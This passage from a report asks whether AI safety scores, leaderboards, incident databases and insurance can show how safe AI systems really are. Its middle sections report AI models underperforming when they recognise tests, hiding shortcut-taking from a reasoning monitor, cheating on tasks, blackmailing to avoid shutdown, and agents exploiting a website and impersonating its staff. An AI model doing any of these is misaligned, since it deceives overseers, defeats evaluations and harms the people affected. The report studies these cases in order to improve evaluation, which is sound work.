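Companies can also raise a security rating by having errors in it corrected. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017) reports that rated companies had complained that the rating methods were secret. The critics included Rohan Amin, then JPMorgan's head of information security. The principles that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published that year give a rated organisation the right to see its rating and the data that changed it, to challenge the rating, and to supply corrections. SecurityScorecard says its correction process is equally open to companies that aren't its customers, who might otherwise have to pay the firm to fix its own mistake.

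Honest corrections can still bias a rating upward. For example, a rating firm's map of a company might wrongly include ten internet addresses and miss ten that belong to the company, with two faulty addresses in each group. The company has a good reason to dispute the two faulty addresses that aren't its own, but no reason to report the two missing ones that are. Bitsight says that corrections raise ratings about as often as they lower them, which is some evidence against a large bias, though this may include corrections that companies did not ask for. A rating firm could reduce the problem by rechecking the whole map whenever a company disputes part of it.

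There is little direct evidence that companies fix only what raters can see. Hospitals' average Bitsight rating rose while reported breaches increased, which could happen if hospitals were gaming the ratings, but also if attacks had increased. The principles also make gaming harder to investigate because, according to SecurityScorecard (2025), they ask rating firms not to publicise individual ratings and to protect what companies disclose in a dispute.

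### Predicting how many points a fix will earn

A company that wants a better rating needs to know how much each fix would raise its score. Hanad and colleagues built a model to estimate this for the email part of one commercial rating. The rating firm keeps its formula secret, and customers could work it out if the firm gave exact answers about many possible fixes. The researchers therefore trained their model to approximate the formula.

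Removing repeats from 375,408 past records left 5,188 distinct sets of results from 40 email checks, each set with a score out of 100. The model learned from the result of each check and from which checks applied, since a company that doesn't use a particular email system can't pass or fail a test of it. For companies not in the training data, its predicted scores were off by an average of 0.78 points. Without information about which checks applied, the average error was 1.46 points.

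Predicting the effect of a fix was harder. The two fixes the researchers tried were publishing an SPF record, which lists the servers allowed to send a company's email, and publishing a DMARC record, which specifies how other servers should handle email that fails such checks.

| Fix | Cases | Average predicted gain | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF record | 8 | 10.1 points | 15.0 points |
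| DMARC record | 51 | 9.7 points | 8.2 points |

The error in the SPF predictions was typically larger than the predicted gain. The researchers added a second model to estimate which predictions were unreliable. It rejected 22.6% of the DMARC predictions, and the average error of the rest was 6.9 points. In one rejected case, the first model had predicted that a fix would lower the score by 1.8 points, but the fix raised it by 25.

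The study measures points rather than attacks, so it can't show whether the fixes that add the most points also prevent the most harm. DMARC may well do both. Gallagher Re found that Bitsight's scores for email settings of this kind predicted email fraud claims better than its other scores did. But a company can also publish a DMARC record that only requests reports about forged email, and a rating that gave full credit for such a record would reward a change that doesn't block any of it.

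Hanad and colleagues accept the formula's secrecy as a condition of their work and try to preserve it, whereas the Chamber's principles favor explaining how ratings work. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but it also makes real improvement harder and prevents buyers from checking what a higher rating means. The formula may not stay secret, either. The imitation came within a point of the real score, although the researchers had historical records that a rated company would lack.

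Giving the most weight to faults that attackers use is safer, because the easiest way to get a good rating is then to make real repairs. Bitsight's 2026 formula moved in this direction by rewarding quick repair of the most severe flaws. But rating firms can't keep changing their formulas to prevent gaming, because customers rely on the ratings in their own decisions. Beauchesne, who introduced the principles for the Chamber, warned that sudden changes of method can disrupt customers' risk models.

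### Choosing which model to submit

Unlike companies rated from outside, AI developers can test several versions of a product and publish the result of the best one. The best-documented case is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B). On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

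These votes measure popularity more than safety, but the same selection is possible on any test that allows private attempts. Arena has also begun to rank safety. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new alignment ranking based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. The report puts Arena's value at $3.1 billion, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service earns $100 million a year.

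In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Developers could see the private scores and decide which version to release.

If a developer tests several versions of a model and keeps the best score, that score will be too high even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score and the developer keeps the luckiest. The expected boost equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.5 for 10 versions to 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

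Arena and the researchers disagreed about how much this matters because they disagreed about the spread of scores across versions. The simulation by Singh and colleagues gives a boost of about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. These figures imply spreads of roughly 27, 65 and 5 points, respectively.

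Arena's figure for the boost from luck alone looks right. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separately projected a boost of 10 points for human voting at a typical number of votes. It projected 41 points if a single AI judge replaced the voters, because repeated voting averages out people's quirks but not those of one judge. Safety benchmarks often use an AI judge, so they may be easier to exploit this way than Arena is.

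A small boost can still change a model's rank when scores are close together. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap, but a developer that can choose the higher of two scores benefits from that kind of error.

Two different versions of a model scored 1,059 and 1,097 on Arena. Part of such a gap may be a real difference in what visitors like. Arena's operators defend selecting for that difference, and The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is a reasonable defence of a popularity ranking. On a safety test, the version chosen for its score would probably be somewhat safer than the others, but luck would probably have raised its score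 too, and the score alone wouldn't show how much was due to each.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to developers.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private score, limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time, choosing more fairly which models to show, retiring open and closed models at equal rates, and listing all retired models. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena lists all retired models publicly, but it still allows several private versions and shares their scores only with the developer. The main improvement is that a model tested in private now has only a preliminary score until it collects enough new votes after release. The new votes remove the part of its advantage that came from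 luck, since it is unlikely to be as lucky again, but the developer still benefits from having picked the version that suits Arena's visitors.

### Training on material close to the test

Developers may also train a model on questions like those in the test. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena's users. They measured how often an AI judge preferred each copy's answers to those of another small model, then tested the copies on MMLU, which measures general knowledge.

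| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard is not its leaderboard and uses no human votes, so the result doesn't show how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard itself. Still, a model can improve a great deal on one kind of test and not at all on another. If a safety benchmark works the same way, a model could learn to refuse dangerous questions phrased in the benchmark's style without becoming safer when users phrase them differently.

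Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer did this on purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) says widespread intentional misconduct is hard or impossible to prove, though it counts Llama 4's results as an admitted case of manipulation.

Gaming can also happen without anyone intending it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly rewrote a program and kept a new version only if it scored higher. In 30% of cases, an improvement on the test did not carry over to other conditions. Some programs had come to detect the test's particular set-up because versions that did so scored higher and were kept. A developer that keeps whichever training change raises its safety score could get the same result without ever looking at the test questions.

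### Documents that earn marks

The easiest way for a company to raise its score may be to publish a new document. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose, Google received a point for naming the program that collects web pages for it and explaining how website owners can opt out. This information is useful to website owners, and the index is openly a measure of disclosure. But the point doesn't indicate whether Google's models are safe, and a buyer who reads the total as a safety score will be misled.

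A company can raise its score just by making promises if the scorecard gives credit for them. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, apparently breaking commitments it had made to governments. Google said it had tested the model before release. Such a scorecard would have counted the commitments in Google's favour while the model card was missing.

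Giving companies points for publishing documents can still be useful, because a detailed report gives outsiders specific claims to check. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on outside testing and loss of control.

### When the model changes its behaviour

The Gemini report also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might look less dangerous by giving worse answers than it could. Newer Anthropic models behaved better in simulated hacking exercises, perhaps partly because they recognised the tests. A developer could cause this problem by accident if training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests.

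Training can also teach a model to hide a fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google wants to avoid penalizing this reasoning because it uses it to see what a model is doing.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes detailed results from Google's report. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Anyone who measured safety by counting those words would have seen a large improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

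If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions track the true number, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. It left about 46 of those 126 unmentioned, compared with about 11 of the original 100, so it also discussed fewer shortcuts overall.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The drop is worrying for third-party scores because many tests for dishonesty rely on a judge that reads the model's reasoning.

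### Hidden and changing tests

The usual defence against training on a test is to keep the questions secret, as MLCommons does for AILuminate. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) recommends keeping tests private or regularly refreshing their content. Secrecy gradually fails if developers can take the test many times, because each score reveals a little about the questions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* proves that the possible score inflation grows with the square root of k/N, where k is the number of attempts and N the number of questions, provided the program can tell individual questions apart. Quadrupling the attempts would double the possible inflation, and quadrupling the questions would halve it. Reducing the number of attempts therefore protects a hidden test about as well as lengthening it by the same factor, and costs the grader much less.

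Testing a model on hidden questions can also reveal them to its developer. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their models on their own servers can collect every prompt Arena sends them. A grader who sends secret questions to a developer's servers should assume the developer could keep them, unless a contract or technical arrangement prevents it.

Replacing the questions helps with both problems. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models, replaced its benchmarks after test questions leaked into training data. But the new questions must differ from the old ones. On Arena, where visitors can ask anything, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

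New tests can also find faults that old ones missed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had earlier reported that some models blackmailed a user in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), they used new scenarios and found four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer that had trained its model only to pass the blackmail test would have learned nothing about these. The new results are case studies, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often.

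Testers can also adapt their attacks to each model's answers. Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security. He describes a public contest in which attackers got all 50 agents to break their rules, succeeding in about one of every 25 chats. This is strong evidence that fixed tests miss weaknesses. It is less helpful for choosing between agents, since all of them failed. A buyer would need each agent's failure rate when attackers put equal effort into each one.

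When a test changes, its old and new scores are no longer comparable. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a leaderboard whose questions gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the other three, although their abilities had not changed. A grader can reduce this problem by retesting older models on the new questions, or by keeping some old questions in each edition to link the scores.

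### Unannounced tests and inside access

Security ratings come mostly from unannounced scans. An AI grader can similarly buy access to the released model like any other customer, which guards against a developer submitting a special version for grading. Arena currently requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one the public will get, and it removes the model from the ranking if it finds a difference.

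Anonymity is hard to maintain. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated manipulation with Arena's data and found that people could move models substantially up or down the ranking by voting strategically, entering extra models or choosing particular prompts. Strategic voting depends on recognising which model wrote an answer, so better anonymity would weaken it. A developer might likewise recognise a grader's account from its unusual questions. An unannounced test also doesn't help if the model can distinguish artificial questions from real ones.

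In the Google example, only someone with access to the company's records could tell that the model had begun to take shortcuts silently. A customer wouldn't see the training run or, in most cases, the full reasoning.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. The non-profit, which evaluates AI models, found them in what it calls a quick review when it tested models that companies had shared with it. It thinks there were probably other attempts to cheat that failed. A leaderboard that checked only whether tasks were complete could have counted the solutions METR found as successes.

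Companies that give an auditor access may still not be forthcoming. For the same collection, METR took 24 incidents from public documents and received only two, anonymously, from the companies in its assessment of February and March 2026. An auditor who relies on what a company chooses to hand over has some of the same problem as a scorecard that relies on what the company publishes. In a stronger audit, the auditor would choose which transcripts and training records to examine, and the company would commit in advance to letting the auditor publish the result.

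## AI incident records as a test of safety scores

Testing whether a safety score predicts failures requires a record of the failures. Several organisations keep public databases of AI incidents, mostly based on news reports. These databases show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong at one company compared with another.

### Three public records

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects cases in which the use of an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report. Human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part, give each incident a number, and list the organisations that developed or deployed the system. According to Stanford HAI, the database had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

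The database kept growing in 2026. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counts 148 new entries from May to July and, in an earlier roundup, 108 from November to January. By mid-November the entry numbers had reached 1828, up 210 from the end of July. These counts go by when an entry was added, and the event itself may be much older. One entry added that summer, for example, was for a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The total for any recent year will therefore keep rising as editors work through old reports, and a researcher's results could depend on when they downloaded the data.

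The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Every day, the OECD takes about 1,000 AI-related events from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, then label the type and severity of harm.

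The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly figure in Stanford HAI's data. By November, the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to enter the system as a separate event, so a long-running story may count more than once.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this method. Two experts separately rated 10 incidents for the severity of 10 kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as well as the experts had matched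 each other, but this is a weak standard because the experts agreed so little. If severity ratings vary this much, a safety score could appear to predict serious harm using one expert's ratings but not the other's.

### Why the totals are not failure rates

The entries range from deadly to trivial. The summer 2026 batch includes a US strike on an Iranian school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. The OECD monitor lists Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered, as an incident, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts as a hazard. A single entry can also cover thousands of people, such as the 8,000 users that Discord's moderation system reportedly banned by mistake.

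Many incidents involve people using AI to do harm. Of the 148 entries from the summer, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, and 25 concerned political influence campaigns. In most of these cases the software probably did what its user wanted. The two groups closest to what safety tests of chatbots and agents cover had 11 entries each, together 15% of the total. Misuse can still reflect badly on a developer with weak safeguards, so a study would have to decide in advance which kinds count.

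The number of entries also depends on what journalists and editors notice. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database overrepresents attention-grabbing cases, and Stanford HAI notes a skew towards English-language media. At least 15 of the summer's entries were about Kosovo because one editor, Atherton, became interested in fake videos around its election and searched back through local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

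Popular products will have more entries even if they are no more dangerous. At least eight of the 11 entries in the group on chatbots and violence, self-harm or similar risks name ChatGPT or GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues assumed that OpenAI had 59% of American teenage chatbot users. If it had the same share of all users and every chatbot were equally risky, six or seven of the 11 entries would name its products on average, and eight or more would do so by chance about a quarter of the time.

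None of the three records measures how much people use AI, so a rising total could mean more use, more reporting or more dangerous systems. The number of entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but in a survey of businesses that Stanford HAI conducted with McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among organisations that reported an incident, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of news is a poor measure of use.

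### Finding out whose model it was

To compare incidents with scores, researchers have to link each incident to a rated company. Hoffmann explains that outsiders generally can't tell which model a harmful system uses. A deepfake, for example, may come from a well-known company's video generator or from an obscure app. The AI Incident Database's list of organisations even includes the entry "Large language model developers", which doesn't identify a particular company.

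Even the victims of an incident may not know which AI models were involved. In October 2026, during safety tests by the company Trajectory Labs, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available models. Epoch's report does not name the models or their developers because Epoch had not verified which models were involved. A good safety score might predict this kind of misbehaviour, but the report can't be used as evidence for or against any developer's score.

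Identifying the model involved in an incident does not establish who was responsible. Hoffmann's six routes to harm include failures of human oversight and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. If a hospital uses a chatbot for a task the chatbot's developer advised against, a study of developers should probably treat the incident differently from a model's failure at its intended task, but a study of hospitals should count both.

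### What a validation study would need

Stanford HAI reports incident totals and safety benchmark results in the same chapter, but it gives the incidents by month and year without dividing them by developer, so readers can't compare the two. OpenAI's studies compared safety tests with flagged replies, which are not the same as incidents. A study that compared scores with incidents would need six things:

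1. **Scores with a fixed date.** The researchers would archive the scores before the period in which they count failures, and note which model or company each score covered.
2. **A defined outcome.** "Harm" is too vague. The outcome could be a chatbot reply that contributed to a physical injury, or an agent that gained unauthorised access to a computer outside its task.
3. **A rule for attribution.** The researchers would decide beforehand how to treat misuse, modified copies of open models, and products that combine several companies' models.
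4. **A measure of use.** Companies would have to disclose the number of conversations or agent tasks, preferably by type.
5. **Independent judges of severity.** At least two people would rate each incident from a description without the names of the company and model. Otherwise, a judge who knows that a company got an F may see its incidents as more serious.
6. **A simple rival forecast.** The researchers would measure how much the safety score improved a forecast based on use and capability alone.

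The last step matters because a safety score may mostly reflect capability. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability, but she bases this on the many incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems and does not calculate a correlation. The correlation could be stronger among chatbots alone or agents alone.

### How many companies would be enough

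Researchers could rank the nine companies in the AI Safety Index by safety score and by rate of harmful incidents, then compare the two rankings. A worthless score would sometimes match the incident ranking by luck. With nine companies, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.7, in either direction, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Two otherwise identical rankings would pass if the first and fifth companies swapped places (a correlation of 0.73), but not if the first and sixth did (0.58).

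A score with a true correlation of 0.5 with real-world failures would be quite useful, but a study of nine companies would fail to detect that correlation about three times in four. A study would need about 30 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it. Repeating the study with each new edition of the index would add limited evidence, because it would largely compare the same companies in the same order. The top three companies have kept the same places in the last three editions.

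The numbers are much larger if the outcome is rare and a company either has a failure or doesn't. Suppose 2% of poorly rated companies have a serious failure each year, compared with 1% of well-rated companies. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% threshold, the number of companies needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

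The researchers would have to follow about 4,600 companies for a year to see about 69 failures, 46 in one group and 23 in the other. A larger difference or a more common outcome reduces the number:

| Yearly failure rate, poorly rated | Yearly failure rate, well rated | Companies needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 5% | 1% | 280 |
| 10.7% | 5.3% | 400 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |

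The third row is probably the most realistic for AI. It assumes that 8% of organisations using AI have an incident each year, as in Stanford HAI's survey, and that poorly rated organisations have twice the risk of well-rated ones. Following 800 organisations is feasible, but the score would have to cover how each one uses AI as well as the model it bought, because organisations using the same model would otherwise get the same score.

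Rating models instead of companies also enlarges the sample, but models from one developer add less information than unrelated ones because they share training methods, safeguards and often faults. If nine companies have ten models each, and the failure rates of models from the same company have a correlation of 0.5, the 90 models provide about as much information as 16 unrelated ones, since 90 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 16.

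Near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't, are another source of data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate from medicine that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. It also describes a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI is similar, a company with one serious incident might have hundreds of near misses. But a score that predicts near misses may not predict harmful events. Careful companies may also report more near misses because they look harder for them.

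No realistic sample can test forecasts of catastrophes. If nine companies operated for ten years without one, those 90 company-years would still be compatible with a yearly risk of about 3% per company. To show that this risk is below one in a hundred million, the standard Stuart Russell has proposed, the same nine companies would have to operate for about 33 million years without a catastrophe.

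### What reporting laws require

Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, and some governments now require them to report the worst ones.

| Law | Start | What developers must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Certain safety and security incidents | State government |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | A state office |
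| EU, AI Act, Article 73 | Not in effect as of November 2025 | Serious incidents | National regulators |

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website, Australia's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid reporting. In an updated version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2026) also list China and South Korea as having reporting rules for general-purpose AI, though China's rule concerns illegal content.

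The reporting thresholds in New York's AI safety law make it hard to test a score. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law's critical incidents include loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, when either leads to death or injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Most developers will probably have nothing to report in most years. Most of the chatbot cases in the AI Incident Database would probably not qualify, since they don't involve theft or a loss of control.

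A hack by OpenAI's AI would be a valuable case in a validation study, but California's law did not cover it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake. The rules may change, since *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November.

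The EU defines a serious incident more broadly. According to RockCyber's *AI Incident and Benchmark Trends* (2026), its definition includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. This would give researchers more cases to count, but they would have to separate injuries from rights violations before comparing either with a safety score.

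Most researchers won't see the incident reports. New York's are exempt from the state's public records law. A state office called DIGIT will oversee the reports, and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If incident reports went through the same platform, regulators could pool them, compare them with safety scores and publish the result without releasing any individual report.

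### Reporting rules that would allow a test

Wei and Heim compare incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, health care and nuclear power. Their framework describes a reporting system by its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to causing harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Several of these features affect whether the reports could be used to test a safety score.

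Wei and Heim distinguish between incident reporting systems meant to help an industry learn and those meant to hold companies to account. They find that few systems do both, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A safety score that counts reported incidents against a company can also discourage reporting.

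US aviation deals with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary reports and remove identifying details. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. It works very well for learning about hazards but wouldn't work for validating scores, which requires matching each report to the earlier score of the company it came from. A neutral body could instead do the matching confidentially and give researchers the results without company names. With only nine companies, though, researchers could probably guess which was which.

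Voluntary reporting may also fail to attract enough companies. A US reporting system for railroads, modeled on the aviation system and also run by NASA, signed up only 23 of about 800 railroads. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical information, so Wei and Heim doubt they would cooperate as airlines do.

Mandatory reporting avoids that problem, but the law needs precise wording. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thieves also took the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. An AI law that exempted incidents during testing could similarly leave out cases like the Epoch one.

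Consumers also complain to companies more often than to governments. In a European survey that Wei and Heim describe, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. AI companies' complaint records therefore probably contain many more failures than a state's files. A regulator could require companies to record complaints and the amount of use in a common format, and let independent researchers draw a random sample. The sample would include the ordinary, fairly common failures that a validation study needs and that laws aimed at catastrophes leave out.

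## How insurers of AI risk use safety scores

Insurance claims provided some of the best tests of security ratings, and claims for AI failures could one day test AI safety scores in the same way. In late 2026, there is still little claims data. Insurers have only recently begun to sell much cover for AI failures, and many are preparing to exclude AI risks from policies that businesses already hold.

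### Exclusions in general policies

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or, for example, defames a competitor. Many US insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that ISO forms underlie about 82% of US property and casualty policies. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three forms that remove losses "arising out of" generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each:

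| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

Insurers file AI exclusions with state regulators before using them. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. Insurers that have filed include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a study by the think tank CSIS, cites press reports that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

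An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to. The data in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) count filings rather than policies, so they don't support the headline. The number of policies with the exclusion could be far higher or lower. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

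Safety scores play no part in these exclusions. Under the broadest ISO form, a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose coverage for a later claim on that project, even if the model had done well in tests. W.R. Berkley's wording is broader still. It excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone might be enough to exclude a claim.

Many other policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and it leaves the insurer and policyholder to argue over whether a loss is covered after it happens. According to CSIS, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance firm, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover.

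### Policies that cover AI failures

A small group of specialists sells cover that names AI explicitly. CSIS describes several of the products:

- **Munich Re's aiSure**, on sale since 2018, pays when an AI system performs worse than a level agreed in advance.
- **Armilla**, an agency backed by the Lloyd's of London syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers underperformance, false answers and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
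- **The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC)** covers failures of AI agents, up to $50 million per customer.
- **Testudo**, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI.
- **AXA XL** sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It does not cover companies that merely use a service such as ChatGPT.

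Conventional cyber insurers are also adding AI cover. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026 and to its intellectual property policy in September (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

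Coverage limits are low compared with the largest losses. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

An insurer's advertising may also differ from what its policy pays. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mostly on public material, and counted a threat as covered if a product's public description named it. They say they would have counted substantially fewer threats as covered if they had required evidence from policy wording. A sales page that promises cover for "hallucination" is therefore weak evidence that the insurer would pay for a particular wrong answer.

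Sources disagree about whether AIUC's certificate includes insurance. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, writes that the certificate comes with insurance for customers of the certified agent. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a security vendor's guide, describes the insurance as a separate product that a company may buy once it has a certificate. A customer who wants to rely on the insurance should ask to see the policy.

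### What underwriters look at

Munich Re has the most direct evidence, since it tests at least some systems itself. CSIS describes an AI mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated and then insured. AIUC requires a certificate based on an audit and technical tests. Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI. This method has the same weakness as cyber security questionnaires, because applicants want to give good answers.

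Many underwriters have almost no information for judging their customers' AI risk. In a 2025 survey, 144 participants in the Lloyd's market said that insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI and can't always tell whether a customer uses it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. These two results don't strictly conflict, since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", but the underwriters' confidence seems to be based on impressions.

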